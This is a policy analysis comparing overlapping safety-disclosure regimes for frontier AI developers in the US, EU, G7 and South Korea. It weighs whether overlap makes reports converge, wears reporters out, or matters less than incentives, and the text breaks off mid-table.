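# Overlapping Disclosure Regimes for Frontier AI Developers and Their Effect on Safety Reporting

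## The instruments labs report under and what each one asks for

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023, governments and international bodies have asked, and in some places ordered, these companies to publish or file information about the dangers of their models and how they limit those dangers. A disclosure regime is any instrument, whether a pledge or a statute, that contains such a request or order.

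A large developer now reports under several disclosure regimes at once, and people who follow the field disagree about how this affects the reports. The reports may converge on the same substance. Companies may copy text from one report into the next, or link to something they have already published. The reports may also lose specific safety content, perhaps because their writers have too many forms to fill in. Much depends on what each regime requires, since a company can reuse an answer only where two regimes require the same facts.

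Most of the regimes build on two kinds of document that some developers were already writing. A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is a standing document on how a company will assess and limit severe risks from its models. It typically names thresholds, such as the point at which a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will have in place by then. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. A system card, also called a model card, comes out with a particular model and describes its capabilities, test results and safeguards.

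The table shows each instrument's status in early December 2026. The "unit" is what the developer describes, which may be its own organisation, its safety framework, a single model, or an incident.

| Instrument | Status | What the developer reports | Unit | When | Reader | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Pledge, July 2023 | Capabilities, limits, suitable uses | Model | Each significant release | Public | None |
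| Canada's voluntary code | Pledge, September 2023 | Capabilities, limits, types of training data | System | No fixed date | Public | None |
| G7 Hiroshima code and OECD questionnaire | Code of October 2023; questionnaire open since 7 February 2025 | Answers on the code's 11 actions | Organisation | In rounds | Public | None |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Pledge, 21 May 2024 | Safety framework and how the company applies it | Framework | By the Paris summit of February 2025, then when it changes | Public; further detail for governments | None |
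| EU code of practice | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Framework, model report, technical documentation, serious incidents | Framework, model, incident | Around each release; incidents within 2 to 15 days | Mainly the EU's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover, under the AI Act |
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Framework, transparency report, internal-use risk summaries, incidents | Framework, model, incident | Yearly review; each release; every 3 months; incidents within 15 days | Public for the framework and transparency report; the state for the rest | Up to $1 million per violation |
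| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | As California, plus an ownership statement | As California, plus organisation | As California, but incidents within 72 hours; statement every 2 years | As California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | As New York, plus an independent audit | As New York | As New York, but statement every year; audit every year | As New York, plus an auditor | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
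| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force since 22 January 2026; no fines for at least the first year | Results of risk assessment and risk management | AI system | Set by ministry notice | Ministry of Science and ICT | Up to 30 million won |

### The pledges

The White House commitments of July 2023 set the pattern. Seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to publish a report on every significant new model. Canada's government followed in September with a code for companies that build or run generative AI. Neither text specified a form, a deadline or an office to receive the reports.

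The G7 countries agreed their own code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that October, in a process named after Hiroshima, where their leaders had met in May. The code lists 11 actions. At first there was no common way to show who was following them, so in 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to design a way of monitoring the code. The OECD produced the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a questionnaire on topics including risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing. The first answers, from 19 companies, went online in April 2025, according to the *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, and the initial round ended with 25 reports. Version 2.0 of the questionnaire is also open to organisations that only deploy AI.

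A Hiroshima report describes the practices of a whole organisation, so a company with five models files one report and does not have to revise it when it releases a sixth.

Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), 16 organisations, including Amazon, Microsoft, Samsung and China's Zhipu, agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris. Signatories have since grown to 20, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of nine frontier AI texts by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

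Each signatory promises to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them, and give examples of situations that would cross them. It also promises not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risk below the threshold. It may withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit, but it should still share them with trusted parties such as its home government.

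These terms carry no sanction, unlike the American statutes that came later, but they are more demanding on thresholds. A developer in California must describe how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds", but the statute does not require it to justify the level it picked or promise to stop.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's 2024 AI Act places binding but broadly worded duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models in Europe. The code of practice, published in July 2025, turns those duties into specific measures. A company that signs and follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the act.

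*From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) describes two tiers. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to nearly all providers, with some exceptions for open-source models. The third chapter, on safety and security, is "only relevant for providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (European Commission, 2025). The act presumes that a model carries such risk once its training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

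For those larger models a signatory produces four things:

- A safety and security framework. This resembles the frameworks that developers already had, though Prović notes that the code is more prescriptive about what to test and when. The signatory must notify the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.
- A model report on each model, covering the risks identified, their analysis and the mitigations. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, has it reaching the AI Office before the model goes on the market; Prović says at release or shortly after.
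- Technical documentation. Under the European Commission (2025) text of the transparency chapter, the provider keeps this up to date, passes relevant parts to companies that build on the model, and gives it to the AI Office on request.
- Reports of serious incidents. The deadlines in CSIS's comparison are two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

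The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained its powers to demand information, inspect models or order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to Hill's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). A company could therefore be answerable today for its newest model but not yet for an older one it still sells.

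### Three state laws with one text

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that share most of their wording. The template is *California SB 53* (2025), whose main duties have applied since 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", which have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU threshold. "Large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, have heavier duties.

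A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. The framework must cover ten topics: standards, thresholds, mitigations, the decision to deploy, outside assessors, updates, the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), incident response, internal governance, and the risks of using a model inside the company. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

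Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. The report gives seven basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its framework. It can put all of this in a system card, so a company that already publishes thorough cards may have little new to write.

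Two further reports go only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A large developer sends one every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, summarizing any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Any frontier developer must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

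New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the earlier text with one modelled on California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's ten framework topics, seven facts and four summaries nearly word for word. Most of the differences from California's law are small. A developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, while California requires only a description of its approach. The incident deadline is 72 hours instead of 15 days. Developers need the regulator's agreement to submit the internal-use summaries on a different schedule, and large developers must file a statement disclosing their owners.

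The New York and California laws match at the start of 2027, but they could later diverge without either legislature voting again. New York put its Department of Financial Services in charge of its law and gave it broad power to make rules. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, contrasts this power with the California agency's narrower authority. The department may consider further reporting requirements, including having companies send it their frameworks.

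Illinois came third, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the shared template and adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. The auditor checks the developer's compliance with the act's framework and reporting duties and assesses its internal controls, but the act does not require the auditor to retest the models. The act also calls for the four risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which would make them easier to compare across companies.

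The Illinois act postpones only the framework and the audit to 2028, so as worded it requires a large developer to summarise in 2027 the assessments it made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. In practice, California and New York will already have required the developer to write one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the combined effect of the three laws a de facto national standard. That seems right for the core duties, since a developer is unlikely to keep its models out of all three states.

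The federal government could still block or override state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge them in court, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thought the New York and California acts could be prime targets. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law to displace them.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, mostly promotes and regulates AI in general, but one article applies to systems trained with computing power above a set threshold. Their operators must identify, assess and reduce risks over each system's life, run a process for managing safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The act does not require them to publish the results. A company that ignores an order to correct a breach can be fined up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), though the ministry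 has promised a grace period of at least a year before it fines anyone.

Binding rules of this kind remain uncommon. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own, including the EU. Only 22 percent of the relevant provisions it identified were in binding law.

### Three meanings of "voluntary"

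Several of these instruments go by the name of voluntary, which hides large differences in what happens to a company that falls short.

The White House, Canadian, Hiroshima and Seoul texts are pledges without a sanction. A company that breaks one risks criticism and nothing else.

Signing the EU code is optional, and the chairs who drafted its safety chapter call it "a voluntary tool" in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. The AI Act's underlying duties are still binding. A provider that doesn't sign must show compliance another way, and the Commission can fine signatories and non-signatories alike up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover for a breach. Prović expected non-signatories to face closer scrutiny, which would make the code the practical route for most providers. This is an informed forecast, since Prović works at the AI Office, but it was written before enforcement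 began.

A developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards in its safety framework, but once it has published the framework under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue it for failing to follow them. New York and Illinois have copied this provision. Breaking a commitment that was only a Seoul pledge in 2024 could therefore lead to a penalty in 2026. Some companies, such as Anthropic with its Frontier Compliance Framework, have responded by writing a separate framework for their legal duties.

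For a developer with $10 billion in yearly turnover, the maximum fine is $300 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California. California and New York fine only large developers for breaching these reporting duties. A smaller frontier developer must still publish the seven facts and report incidents, but neither act sets a fine for failing to do so.

### What the public sees and what only regulators see

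Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* (2025) points out that California requires developers to publish transparency reports on a public website, while the EU requires providers to disclose to regulators. The contrast is fair for reports on individual models, though both systems include some public disclosure and some disclosure to regulators.

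In California, the framework and the transparency report are public. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are confidential. The statute exempts them from the state's public records law on the ground that releasing them could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. The public instead gets a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, starting in January 2027. New York's equivalent starts in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

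A developer may redact its public documents as needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. In Illinois, the auditor will see the unredacted text, and the public will see a redacted audit report.

In the EU, signatories send their full framework and model report to the AI Office. They publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, a condition that is open to interpretation. CSIS lists publication of the framework among the measures common to all nine texts it compares, which overstates how much a European reader can expect to see.

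Outsiders can compare system cards, published frameworks and Hiroshima reports, but they cannot read the model reports filed with the EU or the quarterly summaries filed with California. This makes it harder to judge whether safety reporting is getting better or worse. If a test result disappears from a system card, the company may have stopped reporting it, or it may now report it privately to a regulator.

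### One release, step by step

Suppose a developer with $10 billion in revenue has signed the EU code and the Seoul commitments. On 10 December 2026, it releases a new model, trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, to users in California and the EU. The release triggers the following paperwork.

| Document | Regime | When it is due | Who sees it | Facts that another document also needs |
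|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | SB 53 (and Seoul) | Already online; within 30 days of any material change | Public | Thresholds, mitigations, security of weights, governance: same topics as the EU framework |
| Safety and security framework | EU code | Already with the AI Office; updated when it changes | AI Office; perhaps a public summary | Same topics as the SB 53 framework |
| Transparency report, usually inside the system card | SB 53 | By 10 December | Public | Risk assessments, results, outside evaluators: also in the EU model report. Release date, modalities, uses: also in the EU documentation |
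| Model report | EU code | Before release or shortly after | AI Office; perhaps a public summary | Risk assessments, results, outside evaluators: also in the transparency report |
| Technical documentation | EU code | At release, then kept current | Companies building on the model; AI Office on request | Release date, modalities, uses: also in the transparency report |
| Summary of training content | AI Act | At release | Public | None |
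| Internal-use risk summary | SB 53 | Next quarterly date | California's Office of Emergency Services | May draw on the same tests as the model report |

The Hiroshima report does not appear because a release does not trigger it.

The California and EU requirements overlap most in their frameworks and in their reports on individual models. The two frameworks cover much of the same material, and a developer could plausibly write one document for both. California's transparency report and the EU's model report must both include the results of the company's risk assessments, though California requires only summaries and the AI Office gets the fuller account. Four of the seven plain facts required in California also belong in the EU documentation: the release date, the kinds of output, the intended uses and the restrictions on use.

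Disclosures under different regimes can share a heading but cover different risks. "Catastrophic risk" in California means a contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, certain serious crimes or cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. The EU code also covers large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights, so a developer that pasted its California summary into its EU model report would omit some of the risks the code covers.

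The EU and California rules differ even more on incident reporting. Suppose thieves copy the new model's weights and nobody is hurt. In the EU this could be a serious cybersecurity breach that the company would have to report within five days. In California stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury, so the company need not report it. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and colleagues (2026), which found that the two regimes differ in the categories of harm they use. It also found that neither requires companies to report near misses or provides a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to count.

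If someone did die as a result of the theft, the developer would have ten days to report to the AI Office, 15 days to report to California and, from 1 January 2027, 72 hours to report to New York and Illinois. (CSIS gives 15 days for Illinois, but the deadline in the enacted text is 72 hours.) The three states define the incident almost identically and require almost the same short statement about it, so the developer could send all three the same text. It would have to write the European report separately.

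If the company released a model in January 2027, it would also have to produce transparency reports for New York and Illinois. The same system card would satisfy both requirements, as long as the company supplied the Illinois summaries in machine-readable form. Before releasing anything in either state, the company would also have to file its ownership statements, which list names, addresses and shareholders but contain nothing about the model's safety.

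## Three views of what overlapping regimes do to reports

A company that can send one system card to three states still has to decide how much to put in it. Some people expect convergence as the number of regimes grows, meaning that the regimes will come to require reporting on the same matters and a developer will report the same substance to each. Others expect reporting fatigue, in which developers put less effort into each report because they have more reports to file and more questions to answer. Still others think commercial and legal incentives determine what a company discloses, and that it would disclose much the same if it had fewer forms to fill in. Few people hold only one of these views. Anthropic, for example, has argued both that the new laws codify what responsible companies already do and that competition could tempt companies to disclose less.

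### Overlap makes reports converge

When a developer tests a model's ability to help with biological weapons and chooses safeguards to match, it has one set of facts to report, however many governments want to see them. It can write those facts up carefully once. Each additional regime gives it another reason to get them right, because more people will read them and some of them can penalise mistakes. Readers also benefit because they can compare companies that answer the same questions.

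Officials and business groups have both made similar arguments. The OECD (2025) aligned its Hiroshima questionnaire with several existing risk management systems, hoping to make international schemes more consistent. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) welcomes the questionnaire as a common format that could make companies easier to compare, and contains no complaint about duplicated work. Amanda Craig, who works on AI policy at Microsoft, said in Reuters' *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) that the questionnaire could help by "streamlining the reporting process".

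Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, found that the G7 members' own AI rules fitted the Hiroshima code well, and argued that compatible rules save companies from paying to comply twice. They compared principles, and wrote before any company had filed a Hiroshima report.

The more detailed rules for frontier developers also have much in common. CSIS compared nine texts: six American state bills, the safety chapter of the EU code, the Seoul commitments, and a framework that Anthropic had proposed to legislators. In all nine, a developer writes a safety framework, publishes it (perhaps with redactions), assesses its models for dangerous capabilities, and takes steps to reduce the risks it finds. All but Anthropic's proposal also include security measures.

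The nine texts part company over scope:

- Who has duties. New York and California regulate only developers. Illinois also places duties on outside auditors, as a Michigan bill would. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have reached the operators of computing clusters.
- Which models count. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above the American threshold in May 2026 and about fifteen more above the European one. The American figure is probably too low, since Anthropic has no model among the three and yet has published a framework to comply with California's law.
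- Which risks count. The EU code's list is longer than the American ones, though those have grown too. SB 53 was the first to add loss of control over the model itself.
- How much harm counts. The American bills define catastrophic risk by mass casualties or huge losses, while a single death can be a serious incident in the EU.

A company can therefore expect to describe much the same procedures everywhere, but not the same dangers.

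Company documents show a similar mixture. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that existed that December and includes passages from the EU code and SB 53 alongside them.

| Element | Frameworks that contain it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
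| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Internal or outside oversight | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that try to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Every company explained how it would change its framework, but only eight explained when they would stop developing a model.

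Companies can also include the same element but define it differently. In the versions METR compared, one of Anthropic's thresholds was whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a weapon of mass destruction and use it. OpenAI's threshold was meaningful help to a novice, measured against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's was additional expected harm "at severe scale" from people with low to medium resources. A model could cross one of these thresholds without crossing the others, but METR counts each simply as a threshold.

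Oxford researchers Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, searched the frameworks, model cards and other public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to each measure in the safety chapter of the code's third draft. For most measures, they found passages from at least five companies. They did not treat this as evidence of compliance. A company could supply a relevant sentence without doing everything a measure required, and the drafters revised the code again before it became final.

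This agreement is unsurprising, because the rules were partly based on what companies already did. Some companies were already publishing frameworks before they pledged at Seoul to do so. The people drafting the EU code and the American bills then took advice from many of the same experts and companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio backed SB 1047 and later chaired the EU working group on technical risk mitigation. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice-chair of the EU group on transparency and co-wrote an expert report for California's governor. Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI gave their views on almost all of the rules. CSIS calls this process "coevolution".

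Legislators also took out much of what companies opposed. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and no later bill in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes this requirement. New York dropped a ban on deploying high-risk models. California added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the bill reached the governor. New York then moved its bill closer to the amended SB 53. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, saying it would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other developers already followed.

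Companies can draw on the same sample text. METR's *Published company policies* offers an *Example Safety and Security Framework*, whose title uses the EU code's name for the document. Two companies that publish similar paragraphs may therefore have started from the same draft.

The rules and the practice come from many of the same sources, so they would agree even if the practice were poor. Their agreement also doesn't determine what companies write, since a company required to describe its thresholds can comply with a vague description.

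CSIS concedes that the shared measures are a "minimum common denominator", and cites reviewers who rated the companies poorly. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangers such as bioterrorism. SaferAI gave the best company 34 percent for risk management. Both organisations used their own criteria, so a low score does not mean that a company broke a rule.

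Cohere and Google, which both signed the Seoul commitments, had already responded to them with very different frameworks. Cohere's covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code, and METR found no capability thresholds in it. Google DeepMind's covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment. *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears* (Hersey, 2025) reports that Cohere's head of research, Sara Hooker, wished luck to the policymakers who would have to reconcile the responses when she spoke at the Paris summit in February 2025.

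Supporters of convergence can reply that developers must be asked the same questions before their answers can be compared. Hooker herself welcomed the Hiroshima questionnaire for standardising some of the questions. Legal minimum requirements also make it harder for developers to back out of their commitments. Anthropic argued in the post introducing its compliance framework that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models improve or competition grows.

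The minimum standard could rise as well, since several central provisions of the EU code require signatories to meet the "state of the art". Neither the code nor the AI Act specifies who decides what that is. Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, argue that company practice alone should not settle it and that independent experts should be involved. Otherwise the AI Office would be judging companies against what they already do.

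### Overlap wears reporters out

The staff who can explain a safety test are often the ones who run such tests, so writing reports takes time away from safety work. As questionnaires multiply, a busy team will reuse old answers, link to existing documents and settle for general statements. The reports would then fill with boilerplate, text so general or so often reused that it contains little information about the particular company, model or year. They would also lose specific, checkable content such as thresholds, test results and named duties. This loss, called thinning, can happen even as a report grows longer.

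Even if no one becomes tired or careless, having to state a fact in more documents could give a company more reason to leave it vague. A company might retest its models every four months and give that figure in its framework, its Hiroshima report, an EU filing and a system card. If it changes the interval to six months, someone has to correct all four documents, and a reader who finds two different figures may suspect the company of hiding something. If the documents had said only "we retest our models regularly", no one would have to correct them.

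Industry complained early on about the volume of paperwork. Several unnamed providers of general-purpose models endorsed the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, an undated document in the German parliament's lobbying register. They objected to the "scale, cadence, and redundancy" of the reporting that the second draft of the EU code would have required. They argued that rerunning evaluations every six months and regularly assessing whether they were following their own frameworks would divert safety staff from more useful work. They also pointed to one commitment that duplicated the documentation required by another. The duplication they described was within a single draft code, not between regimes.

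In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, an August 2025 letter to California's governor, OpenAI recommended that the state "avoid duplication and inconsistencies" by treating developers that had signed the EU code as compliant with state rules (Lehane, 2025). EuroISPA (2025), which represents European internet service providers, joined other trade groups in calling for a simpler EU code.

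Governments saw the problem too. After 20 organisations in ten countries tested the Hiroshima questionnaire in 2024, the G7 planned to map existing reporting frameworks "to prevent duplication", according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process reporting* (2024).

None of these complaints describes a company that cut detail from a report because its staff were overstretched. Peter Sarlin, co-founder of the AI developer Silo AI, complained in Paris about the time voluntary commitments take, but he didn't describe such a case either. Hersey quotes him as calling them a way to "maybe bridge the gap" between practice and legislation, while "adding yet another complexity that practitioners eventually need to spend time with". He spoke three days after the Hiroshima questionnaire opened and two months before the first answers appeared, so he could not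 have been judging their quality.

Companies that complain of duplication have sometimes also asked for changes that a shorter form would not provide. The providers behind the position paper proposed replacing descriptions of all tests and results with "a general statement explaining any testing carried out on the model", arguing that test results may contain trade secrets. They also wanted providers to decide whether to publish the results of outside evaluations.

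*The Safe Harbor Trap*, by the pseudonymous blogger nomadsvagabonds, raises a similar objection to OpenAI's proposal. It argues that Lehane confused harmonisation, which aligns definitions and cuts duplicate paperwork, with substitution, which lets one regime stand in for another. Because EU model reports go to the AI Office, substitution could have let a company that had signed the EU code satisfy California without publishing anything there.

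OpenAI also weakened its case as it applies to frontier developers, most of which are large firms. Its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, a public version of the argument, says of compliance costs that "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

A company with billions in revenue may still have only a few people who can explain its tests for biological risk, and it cannot quickly hire more. Several reports fall due around the same release, when those people are busiest. The company may therefore be right that paperwork is crowding out safety work, even if it also has a selfish reason to complain.

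### Incentives decide what companies disclose

Some critics think the companies would hold back the same information even under a single disclosure regime. In 2024, current and former employees of leading AI companies warned that nobody could rely on those companies to share information about risks voluntarily, as Computer Weekly reported. They wanted better protection for whistleblowers.

Lisa Soder, a researcher at the policy organisation Interface, complained in Paris that the Seoul documents were full of phrases like "we may decide" to share information with governments. xAI's framework, in METR's excerpt, outlines thresholds that the company "may utilize". Fatigue is a poor explanation for this vagueness, because writing "we will" takes no more effort than writing "we may".

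In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published the basic economic result on when a company will reveal what it knows. If a company can prove what it discloses, and disclosure costs nothing, it will reveal even bad news, because readers will assume the worst about anything it leaves out. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Smith, illustrates the reasoning with students' grades.

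Suppose students' grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0, and each student can either show an employer a genuine transcript or keep quiet. Employers treat each student who keeps quiet as having the average grades of all the students who do.

1. At first, only students with at least 3.8 show their transcripts. The rest lie between 2.0 and 3.8, so employers assume that a silent student has 2.9.
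2. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 now does better by speaking up. Once they have, the average among the silent falls to 2.45.
3. Students above 2.45 follow, and the average drops to about 2.2.
4. This continues until silence implies a grade of 2.0, and even the weakest student gains nothing by it.

This process is called unravelling. If it worked for frontier AI, readers would assume that a missing test result was the worst possible one, and developers would publish their results to avoid that suspicion. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008), Milgrom later considered what role this leaves for disclosure laws.

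Unravelling stops early if disclosure is costly. In a model of 1983, Robert Verrecchia gave it a fixed cost, *c*. A student with grade *T* is then indifferent between speaking and silence when

*T* − *c* = the average grade of students at or below *T*.

With grades spread evenly from 2.0, that average is (2.0 + *T*)/2, so the cut-off is *T* = 2.0 + 2*c*. If the burden of showing a transcript is equivalent to 0.3 grade points, the 30 percent of students with grades below 2.6 don't disclose them. At 0.6, the cut-off is 3.2 and 60 percent don't disclose. At 1.0 or more, nobody discloses.

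Smith notes that the cost, *c*, may be the work of producing and checking the information or the damage done when competitors see it. The equation is the same in both cases, so this model fits both the fatigue view, in which an overworked safety team can raise *c*, and the incentive view, in which a cautious legal department can raise it.

The work of reporting and the strategic harm it can do come from different facts, however. Some facts take a long time to write up, but once a company has done so, reporting them again takes much less work, so a second regime that wants the same facts should add little. Strategic harm comes from disclosing facts that would help a rival, an attacker or a plaintiff, even if they fit in one line.

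Business research has found companies withholding facts of the second sort. Smith cites Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2021), who found that managers on conference calls sometimes refuse to answer questions about amounts of money, places and times. The researchers attribute these refusals to reluctance to reveal commercially valuable information. Managers could have answered many of the questions in a few seconds.

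In 1985, Ronald Dye found that unravelling can also fail when readers do not know whether a company has the information. Suppose that one student in five has no transcript and cannot prove it. These students' grades average 3.0, but employers cannot tell them from students who are hiding a bad transcript. Students with grades below about 2.6 therefore keep quiet, and employers treat anyone who shows no transcript as a 2.6, even a student with a 2.1. If half the students have no transcript, the cut-off rises to about 2.8.

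Developers can also hide unfavorable safety test results by leaving them out. When a system card omits a test of whether the model can help with biological weapons, readers can't tell whether the developer never ran the test or ran it and disliked the result. A regime could remove this ambiguity by requiring every developer to run a particular test and report the outcome, but SB 53 leaves most decisions about what to test and report to the developer.

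Verrecchia and Dye both assume that whatever a company discloses is true, perhaps because an auditor or a court would catch a lie. If nobody can check, careful and careless companies can write the same reassuring sentence, and readers learn nothing from it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, criticises SB 53 on this ground. The law provides no systematic way to verify that companies keep their commitments, so enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also sets no minimum standard. A company could lawfully write that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk, or drop a commitment by publishing a new version of its framework. (The company would have to justify a material change, but nobody has to approve it.)

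A law that makes promises binding may lead companies to make vaguer ones. Once the attorney general can sue a company for breaking its own framework, a promise to complete five named tests before release is riskier than a promise to carry out appropriate testing, because it is much easier to prove that the company ran only four tests than that its testing was inappropriate. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) addresses a related problem by modeling how new reporting requirements affect what companies disclose voluntarily.

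Anthropic expected SB 53 to improve incentives instead, warning that without it developers "could face growing incentives to dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. If every large developer has to report, none can gain an advantage by not disclosing. Both effects could occur together, so that more companies disclose something but each commits to less.

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered a different explanation that doesn't require a company to have bad news. They argued that organisations such as schools and hospitals adopt the plans, offices and procedures that society expects of them. These bring legitimacy and resources whether or not they help with the work. Following them strictly could get in the way of the work, so organisations keep the formal structure visible, let staff use their own judgement, and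 avoid close inspection.

A safety framework could serve the same purpose. Governments and customers expect a serious AI company to have one, so a company might publish a document with risk tiers, a committee and a yearly review, but still schedule its model releases around commercial deadlines. Each new regime would add to the display. The document might be long and precise, so a reader could not detect the gap between it and the company's practice from the text alone. An auditor with access to the company's records could, which is one reason the Illinois audits may matter more than another published report.

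The incentive view can become too flexible if it explains hiding a bad result as a company's attempt to look safe and publishing one as an attempt to look honest. Companies do publish unwelcome results. METR quotes OpenAI's finding that some of its models, before safeguards, were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Smith reports a similar problem in finance, where managers issue more forecasts of bad news than voluntary disclosure models can explain.

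Economists have answers to this, including the value of a reputation for candour and the fear of lawsuits over concealed bad news. In AI it is also unclear what counts as bad news, since a dangerous capability is evidence of a powerful product. But the theory cannot predict how much a given developer will hide. Verrecchia (2001), in *Essays on Disclosure*, admitted that the field had no unifying theory, only highly stylised models that each examined a small part of the problem. The models are more useful for suggesting where to look for omissions, namely among facts that are easy to write down and awkward to reveal.

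### What each view predicts

Copied text alone is not enough to show which of these views is right. A developer might repeat a paragraph because two regimes require the same fact, because nobody had time to write another, or because its lawyers had already approved the wording. Answers by reference, which point to another document instead of stating the information, are also inconclusive. The link may lead to the requested test result or to a general page that doesn't contain it.

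The views differ more over what information is missing and whose reports lack it. They also differ over what would happen if developers could use a shared template, one form that several regimes accept. The predictions below are tendencies, and more than one could hold for the same developer.

| | Convergence | Fatigue | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | The same facts recur where regimes require the same matters, and new text appears where they differ | Whole passages recur, including outdated ones and ones that do not fit the question; copying grows with the number of reports | Approved wording recurs on sensitive subjects, even when the developer has time to rewrite it |
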